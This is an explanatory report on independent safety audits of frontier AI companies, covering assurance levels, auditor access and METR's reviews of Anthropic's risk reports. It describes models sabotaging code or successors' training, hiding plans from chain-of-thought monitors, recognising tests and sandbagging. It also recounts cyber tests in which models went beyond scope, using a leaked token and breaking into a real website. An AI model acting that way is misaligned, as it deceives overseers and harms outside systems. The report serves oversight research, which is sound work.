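# Independent, standardised safety audits of AI systems and their use to the public, developers and regulators

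## What a safety audit is and the case for having one

An independent safety audit of an AI system is a check by outsiders on whether the system and the company behind it are as safe and secure as the company claims. Outside accountants routinely examine companies' books, and independent laboratories routinely test consumer products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, argues for auditing the leading AI companies and reports that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or consumer products do.

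The paper is a statement by advocates of such audits. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote them, on the principle, as Fortune (2026) put it, that "AI companies shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework". The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that test AI models or other products themselves. Their definitions are careful and worth using, but their predictions about what audits would achieve need separate evidence. This evidence is more urgent now that six large companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

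### Asymmetric information

Suppose a clinic wants an AI system to draft letters to patients. The staff can try a few products for an afternoon and find out which one writes well. They cannot learn in that time how often each product makes up a dosage, whether a stranger could trick it into releasing another patient's records, or how carefully the developer tested it. The developer knows much more about all of this, but also wants to make the sale. Economists use the term asymmetric information when one side of a deal knows more than the other about what is being exchanged.

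In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars to show how much damage it can do when sellers know more than buyers. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a good one or a "lemon". A buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on offer then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market. In Akerlof's worked example, the market disappears altogether, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, who will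 not pay p for it.

Brundage and colleagues expect something similar in AI. A cautious developer pays for testing and safeguards, while a careless one can make much the same safety claims and spend less. If customers cannot tell the two apart, they reward developers for claiming to be safe, whether or not the claims are true.

Akerlof also listed safeguards that markets develop, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name works because a disappointed customer can go elsewhere next time, which assumes that the customer discovers the poor quality. The owner of a used car learns its quality by driving it, but a buyer of AI may never learn how good the system is. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. "Credence attributes", such as safety against rare threats, come to light only through many observations or at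 great cost. "Potemkin attributes" cannot be discovered through any amount of outside observation, because only insiders have the information. How thoroughly a developer tested a system before release is a Potemkin attribute.

A more important difference from Akerlof's used-car market, where the buyer bears the cost of a lemon, is that AI systems can harm people who never bought them. For example, a criminal might use an AI system to break into the computers of a hospital that was never a customer of the system's developer. Even perfectly informed buyers would have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, so the case for audits has to cover regulators and the public as well as customers.

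In theory, a safe developer should publish proof that its system is safe. If disclosure is free and buyers can check it, the best seller discloses and buyers take silence from the rest as a bad sign. The next best seller then has to disclose too, and so on down to the worst. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this process often stalls. Sellers publish the flattering figures, delay or bury the others, and add complexity that hides what matters.

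They also built a small artificial market to see how people choose when they have incomplete information about AI systems. Each of 330 participants made thirty decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews, either alone or by delegating to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90 percent of the time and bad ones about 15 percent. Some participants saw a truthful but incomplete accuracy label, which showed a high score for every good system and a third of the bad ones. When six of the ten systems were bad, picking at random gave a 40 percent chance of getting a good one, and picking among the high scorers raised that to about 67 percent. When nine were bad, picking among the high scorers gave only a 25 percent chance.

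With the label, people mostly avoided low-scoring systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when most systems were bad. The experiment defined "quality" as accuracy and good training data, so it provides no direct evidence about safety. But it suggests that an incomplete signal can be useful, and that its usefulness depends heavily on how many bad products can also obtain it.

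Requiring companies to publish everything would not close the gap either. Brundage and colleagues point out that some details are dangerous to publish, such as exactly how a safeguard against chemical weapons works, and others mean little to non-specialists. An auditor is supposed to see such material in confidence and explain to everyone else what it means.

### Models, systems and the meaning of "audit"

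Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the model together with what surrounds it in use, including standing instructions, filters that block certain requests, and tools such as a web browser. A company can change the model, its surroundings or both without changing the product's name. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in less than a year, ChatGPT moved from the model GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then to a version that could handle images, and then gained an image generator. A user could have learned very little about the last version from an audit of the first.

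The developer is the company that trains a model or substantially extends what it can do. A clinic that buys access to someone else's model is not a developer. Most audit proposals concern developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Brundage and colleagues include AI that is up to one year behind the best.

An evaluation is any measurement or analysis of what an AI system does or of how its developer works. Counting how often a model gives usable instructions for making a poison is an evaluation, and so is studying who in the company can halt a release. Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether one specific claim is true, for example that a training run used no more computing power than the company stated. An audit draws on both and is a systematic, evidence-based check by a qualified party of whether stated claims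 are true or written requirements, called criteria, are met.

An auditor needs something to check a company against, and the company's own promises can be too easy to meet. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could quickly confirm without making anyone safer. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against the law and good industry practice as well as the companies' own promises. For frontier AI, they add that the auditor must come from outside the company and have deep, secure access to non-public information.

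"Safety" and "security" also need separating, since people from different trades use them for overlapping things. At an October 2024 workshop, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne, said that AI security protects the AI system from the outside world, and AI safety protects the outside world from the AI system. The theft of a model's weights is a security failure, while a model giving a patient harmful advice, with no attacker involved, is a safety failure. A security failure can easily lead to a safety failure, because a thief with the weights can try to strip out the safeguards, so auditing only one leaves a large gap. "Safety audit" here means a check on both.

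### How an audit differs from other checks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score may be good evidence within an audit, but on its own it doesn't show whether the test suits the claim, whether the system on sale is the one tested, or whether the developer knew the questions. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers, and such access can distort a score even if a company never trains on them.

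Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. If a red team gets past a safeguard, it proves that the safeguard can be bypassed, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the result depends on the team's skill and how long it tried. An auditor would want to know how skilled the team was and how long it spent, and would then have to decide whether the result meets the audit criteria.

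A certificate is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets set criteria. It may be based on an audit, but Cihon and colleagues note that the check can also be as light as reading the application documents. They describe two ways certificates go wrong. In the first, a system is certified without meeting the criteria. In the second, the company meets every criterion but the scheme still fails to achieve its purpose, as when a developer puts all its engineers through ethics training and then sells a dangerous product. Better auditing can fix the first fault but not the second, which comes from the choice of criteria.

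Public ratings put several companies on one scale, usually by scoring what they have published. The rater chooses the scale and needs nobody's permission.

A regulator's inspector has legal powers, which may include demanding entry, ordering changes and starting proceedings that end in a fine. An auditor normally has only the access that the contract provides and can only report. A regulator may rely on an auditor's findings, but the regulator still decides the legal consequences. An accident investigator, finally, starts from a known harm and works back to its causes, whereas an auditor has to look for problems that may not have caused harm yet. Outside scrutiny has often arrived only after an accident. Drug companies, for example, did not need approval to sell a new medicine until a preparation of sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues collect several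 such cases.

### Four borderline cases

A company's internal team, with full access and a written procedure, can do work that meets the definition of an audit, since an employee can be a qualified party. The team may also know more than an outsider could learn in a month. But its audits, while useful to managers, are weak evidence for everyone else, because the team is not independent and outsiders cannot tell a candid report from a convenient one. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Manheim and colleagues write that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", a show of safety to protect a company's reputation.

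The second case is an outsider who reviews the company's own tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. In the same chapter, they also write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist. These statements are in tension, but a sensible reading is that the review was an independent audit of limited scope. A reviewer in this position can judge whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but takes much of that evidence on trust. According to Cihon and colleagues, research on certification schemes favours assessors who gather their own evidence, because an applicant who supplies all the paperwork can mislead them.

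A rating made only from public documents has the opposite strengths. The rater owes the company nothing and can cover firms that refuse to cooperate. The rater can tell from a website whether a company has published a safety framework (its policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them), but not whether the staff follow it. Published material also rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened a bad result. Such a rating can amount to an audit of what companies disclose, but not of how safe they are.

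Tests that government institutes run before a model's release are the hardest to distinguish from audits. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested unreleased models and found problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Government testers have no product to sell, and some developers have given them access that customers don't get, including to a model's intermediate reasoning and internal documents. But a test is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when somebody compares the result with a claim or a criterion and states a conclusion. Testing a model also reveals little about the company, such as who there could steal the model's weights. The results go out of date quickly because developers often update a system without inviting outsiders to test it again.

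### The argument for audits

People who favour independent, standardised audits give many reasons for them, but most of the reasons fit into one chain.

1. Outsiders cannot see for themselves how safe an AI system is.
2. An auditor with access can find out enough to matter.
3. People can compare the results across systems and companies.
4. The auditor reports what it finds, including what the developer would rather keep quiet.
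5. Users, developers and regulators act on the findings.
6. As a result harm falls, and the public gains sound reasons for trust or distrust.

The first premise is the best supported, for the reasons already given, although it is a matter of degree. Outside researchers with ordinary customer access find serious faults, but they can't see how often a rare failure occurs across millions of uses or what happened inside the company before release.

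The faults that government testers found before release give the second premise some direct support. These cases show that outsiders can find some faults, but not what share of the faults the testers found. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The third and fourth premises concern the auditors more than the technology. Two honest auditors who use different tests may produce reports that can't be compared, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

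The fifth is where a well-made audit could most easily fail to have any effect. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, one group saw everything relevant about each AI system. They avoided the bad ones, yet handed over only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and earned around 20 percent less than they could have. If people forgo earnings when the information is complete and the stakes are a few pence, it would be rash to assume that a busy purchasing manager will read an audit report and act on it.

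The sixth premise contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. Audits might reduce harm without anyone outside the industry noticing, or reassure the public without making anything safer. The wording "trust or distrust" matters because an audit of a dangerous product succeeds if it leaves people rightly suspicious and does harm if it makes them comfortable with the product.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its premises. Someone who gave each premise an independent chance of four in five would give the whole about one in four. That is probably too low, because the premises can be partly true and audits can help in some ways even if one of them fails. For example, a developer that repairs a fault found by an auditor makes its system safer even if the report stays confidential and no customer ever compares the system with another. Brundage and colleagues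 emphasise this benefit, arguing that outsiders bring expertise and a scepticism that close-knit teams tend to lose. The fifth premise also does not require all three audiences to act on the findings, since a regulator who does so could make up for customers who ignore them. But a confidential report does not help buyers choose a system or members of the public decide whom to believe.

The following sections therefore test each premise separately, beginning with what an auditor can find out. Audits of AI companies are too new to have produced much direct evidence on several of the premises. Where that evidence is missing, the nearest substitute is the record of older schemes in food hygiene, pollution control, finance and workplace safety.

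## What auditors examine and how certain their findings can be

The case for audits rests on auditors with access being able to learn enough to be useful. Whether they can depends on which parts of the company they examine, how much the company reveals and how much time they have. It also depends on the kind of conclusion they want to reach, since showing that a system can fail is easier than showing how rarely it fails.

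### Three places to look and four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three parts of a frontier AI company. The first is its models and systems, including their filters and login controls. The second is its computing hardware, including how much there is, who can access it and what it is running. The third is governance, which covers who can approve a release, how staff respond to an incident and whether people follow the written rules.

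Computing hardware is the least obvious of these. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, so an auditor who can account for all of a company's computing might spot an undisclosed training run. If the company itself can't account for it all, it may be hiding something or may have lost track of what its staff are running, and an auditor would want to know in either case. Governance matters partly because it affects how far auditors can trust the other evidence. For example, a test report is less reliable if its author was under pressure to approve a launch.

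The same paper sorts the risks into four categories. Intentional misuse includes a criminal using a model to carry out a cyberattack. Unintended system behaviour includes an AI system permanently deleting important files while doing another task. Information security covers the theft of model weights or customer data, and tampering with either. "Emergent social phenomena" are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

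Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. Every incident that fell outside the categories either did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The researchers deliberately leave out slower changes, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI, and concentrate on harms that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, are narrower. They do not cover emergent social phenomena, so an auditor who checked only compliance with these laws could pass a company whose chatbot was harming lonely users.

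### How a true finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything it tested and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

"Portfolio blindness" means examining the best-known or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a company's public chatbot refuses to write malicious software, while the company's engineers use another version with fewer filters and permission to change the company's code.

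"Configuration drift" happens when the system around the model changes. An auditor might find in March that an assistant never sends customer data to outsiders, because it has no means of contacting them. In April the company connects it to email. The March finding was correct, but it no longer applies to the product, even though the model's weights are the same.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to attack a computer network when somebody asks it outright, yet help with every step when a program splits the job into twenty innocent-looking requests. Testing the model alone can also make a company look more dangerous than it is, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

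The remaining error is to judge a company's security by its public service alone. An auditor may find that the service has sound passwords, usage limits and good monitoring, but these help little if the stored model weights are much less well protected. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had AI research stolen.

Their remedy is to audit the whole company. That is expensive, and for some time most audits will cover only part of a company. Readers of a partial audit should look for the auditor's reasons for thinking the part examined resembles the rest.

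### What access lets an auditor see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The company may give the auditor much more access than customers get, by letting the auditor switch off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that also answers harmful requests. Without such access, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a safeguard is hiding it.

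Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The auditor may see activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, or log-probabilities, which express how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Log-probabilities help with rare failures because an auditor can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

White-box access is full access to a model, including the ability to fine-tune it, or train it a little further. If a model fails at a dangerous task but succeeds after fine-tuning, it probably already had the ability. The auditor can also use the model's internals to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that red-teaming with access to the internals gives more robust results than red-teaming with outputs alone. The main benefit of white-box access is fewer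 false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that the auditor misses.

People in the field do not yet use these terms consistently. Brundage and colleagues count access to logits, the raw scores behind log-probabilities, as black-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues would call it grey-box. An auditor that reports "black-box access" therefore needs to list what it could see.

Deep access is of little use without time and equipment. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. It ran five tasks on the model's ability to do AI research and did not try to assess whether the model had good or bad aims. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a criminal could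 make it by fine-tuning it, but few outsiders have the computing infrastructure for such an experiment. OpenAI therefore did the work itself and asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results, as its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains. The assessors did not repeat the experiment, but their comments changed the final procedure.

Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Someone with access to a model's log-probabilities can work out details of its design, and a helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal. Auditors who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

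Other industries deal with such problems through confidentiality contracts, monitored laptops, supervised reading rooms and "clean teams", whose members see the secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. A company can also let auditors run tests on a model's internals remotely, without handing over the weights. Ideally the auditor's questions stay secret too, because a developer that sees them can train a model to pass. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software to protect both sides' secrets, but according to Brundage and colleagues only on small systems not in commercial use.

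Confidentiality can also limit what the public learns. In contract extracts that OpenAI published, an assessor's work on an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs written approval before publishing.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels grade the audit rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

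| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
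| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the last two dates assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

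At AAL-1, a small team runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, does some red-teaming and reads what the company provides. It can find abilities that show up under standard tests, basic safeguard failures and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. But it largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. It would probably miss an undisclosed system, an ability that only elaborate prompting brings out, or staff who ignore a well-written procedure.

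An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers receive. This should expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditor could still miss a sophisticated fraud or problems in the parts it did not sample.

AAL-3 is designed to catch most deliberate concealment. Several audit organisations would follow the company for years, with automatic monitoring of its models and computing, so a large training run would be hard to hide. It could still fail if the company tampered with the monitoring or if several parties colluded.

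At AAL-4, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several unconnected teams would verify the same facts. They would destructively test hardware samples for signs of tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues base this level on arms control and suggest that a future safety agreement between the United States and China might need it. A completely new method of evasion could still work, even at this level.

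The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because at AAL-3 auditors stop assuming that the company is honest. An AAL-2 audit could be very useful for finding a company's careless mistakes but almost useless for detecting skilled deception.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an auditor holds 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 in 1,000, and lower when *p* is higher. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. In general, *n* tests with no harmful answers give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

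If the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 harmful answers a day. The true number might be zero, but the auditor cannot tell from this test. To lower the limit to ten a day, the auditor would need three million clean tests.

Even the limit of 10,000 depends on favourable assumptions, including that the tests are independent and that the auditor recognises every harmful answer. If the 3,000 conversations are 100 questions, each reworded thirty times, they may be worth little more than 100 tests, and the limit rises towards 3 in 100. If the software that marks the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles to 20,000 a day.

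The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 1 percent of real conversations are long exchanges with people in distress, and the auditor's tests are all short and cheerful. The clean result then provides no evidence about 100,000 conversations a day, and adding another million short, cheerful tests would not help. Misuse is even harder to sample. An attacker searches for the rare input that works and then reuses it repeatedly, so the average failure rate matters less than how long the search takes.

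Auditors can assess common, moderately harmful failures well by counting them in tests. They cannot run enough realistic tests to measure the risk of a rare catastrophe, so they have to examine the developer's argument that one is unlikely.

### METR's review for Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an argument of this kind about sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low, but not fully negligible". It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in computer code or corrupting the training data of its successors. Much of the case rested on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could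 not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

A small team at METR examined this argument over about ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team received the unredacted report, a critical review by another group inside Anthropic, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour and the evidence behind an earlier internal safety ruling. METR already had its own measurements of the models' abilities. It considered running a new test of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its models, but decided that the available test would reveal little.

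METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which the analysis depended. These included that nobody had trained the model to perform worse on the relevant tests, and that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview before publication. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is only slightly better than no check.

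The checklist led to the most useful correction. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The first answer appears to have been an honest mistake, but it concerned a central piece of evidence. A model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing it down without giving up the plan, which would falsely reassure anyone who monitors its written reasoning.

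An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. One of the three significant issues was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost instinctively, without any written reasoning that would reveal it. METR also thought that the model might recognise a test without saying so in writing, which would make the tests of its behaviour less reliable. It objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage by some of the nine routes. METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was low.

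Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and changed nothing. METR considered the redactions in Anthropic's own report reasonable. But the checklist answers remain secret, and METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into the models. These limits fit the AAL-1 label that Brundage and colleagues gave the review. METR could find weak reasoning and honest errors, but a company determined to deceive it might well have succeeded.

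### Later reviews and the level reached by late 2026

METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk reports, and its criticisms have often been sharper. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also complained that the main evidence for limits on the model's abilities was a small survey of employees.

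Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, had methodological faults and had probably overstated the model's ability. This was mildly reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that is not available when deciding whether to release a model.

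In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations.

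A lighter review followed in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

By then Anthropic had begun a much deeper arrangement with METR. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic would have no veto over the risk analysis METR published.

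Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

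In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement has practical consequences, but one case can't show that deeper access caused it, particularly as the models had also become more capable.

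AAL-1 was therefore an established practice at Anthropic by late 2026, although the briefest reviews barely reached it. OpenAI has described testing of a similar depth. METR's embedded team had some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but AAL-2 also involves months of work, repeating the company's own tests and confirming that customers receive the model the auditor examined. METR's published findings concern one area of risk and came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. They look like part of an AAL-2 audit. Nothing published comes close to AAL-3. The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 may have been right about what was possible, but published audits had not yet reached that level.

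### Systems that change after the audit

METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. By then METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The same thing had happened in the spring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that its conclusions do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, although METR had tested an early version of it in March. Both reviews clearly stated which models they covered, but a customer who had heard only that "METR reviewed Anthropic" could easily have assumed that the conclusions applied to the newest model.

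Brundage and colleagues think some findings become misleading within days or weeks, so they suggest checking each part of a company as often as its rate of change requires. An auditor might examine the safety culture once or twice a year, reassess the models after every major release, and use software to monitor continuously for changes in how a system behaves. The auditor would also list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its filters, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. This would be harder than in most industries, because developers update AI systems so often and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

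AI abilities are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for those relevant to AI research. METR, for example, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos was at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. An auditor with a safety threshold of 40 hours could not have told from this estimate whether the model had crossed it.

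### Models that behave differently under test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. It might perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it does in ordinary use. Either would undermine the 3/*n* calculation, even if the auditor's questions were a perfect sample of real conversations, because the test itself would change how the model behaved.

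In March 2026, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly because it thought the test results for Claude Opus 4.6 might look more reassuring than they should, as the model could tell that it was being tested. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic accepts that the problem is open, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

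OpenAI reports that access to the chain of thought let outside assessors identify cases of sandbagging that might not have been visible in the answers. But METR's objection to the first sabotage report applies here too, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Grey-box or white-box access may help, because the auditor can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internals as well as in what it writes.

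Researchers have also tested auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it. Auditors succeeded in the trials that Anthropic cited in 2025, but METR was unimpressed because the planted behaviour was broad, surprising and easy to trigger. The trials provided little evidence on METR's question of whether auditors could catch something rare and subtle.

### Accidents during testing

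Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by outsiders. Both happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of information.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave the models it was testing internet access, so that they could work as real attackers do, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It told the models which simulated networks to attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. In one of these two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's AI agent had left in public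 view, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, but the set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that anyone else's system contacted the server. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

The second test, run by the security company Irregular, should have had no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured it. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site and operated it with login details it found. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's data.

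Giving auditors more access can make a test more informative, but it also makes an accident more serious. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do without its safeguards has to run it without them, and must contain it at least as well as the developer would. OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees on internet access, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Developers have good reason to check an auditor's security before handing over such a model, but a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny could also use security as an excuse for delay.

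## The standards that make audit results comparable

Two auditors with the same access to the same model can report different results without either making a mistake. One may allow the model ten attempts at each task and the other only one. They may also disagree about whether a partly harmful answer counts as a failure. Anyone who wants to compare two companies, or one company in different years, therefore needs auditors to follow the same standards.

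A standard can specify how to run a test, what result is good enough, or how an organisation must manage its risks. Government AI institutes have published guidance on how to run automated tests. The AILuminate benchmark sets thresholds for grading chatbots from "Poor" to "Excellent". ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how organisations manage risk. Some schemes, such as AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, combine these types of requirement. Others, such as AEF-1, govern the evaluators themselves.

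A pass under one standard does not imply a pass under another, though the two are easy to confuse. An auditor can follow the testing guidance fully and still find that a model is dangerous. A chatbot with a good grade may come from a developer that has no emergency plan, and a company with a risk-management certificate may still release a harmful model.

### How to run a test

In July 2026, institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, builds on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the draft in January and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for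 Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance and the draft both cover automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers.

An evaluator first states the objective, such as comparing several models or estimating how much one model could help a criminal, because different objectives may need different tests. The evaluator then defines the construct, meaning the specific ability or behaviour to measure. For example, an evaluator could test "finding common flaws in a website's code without human help", but "hacking ability" is too vague. The definition should also list what it excludes, such as breaking into power stations, so that nobody later applies the result to those abilities.

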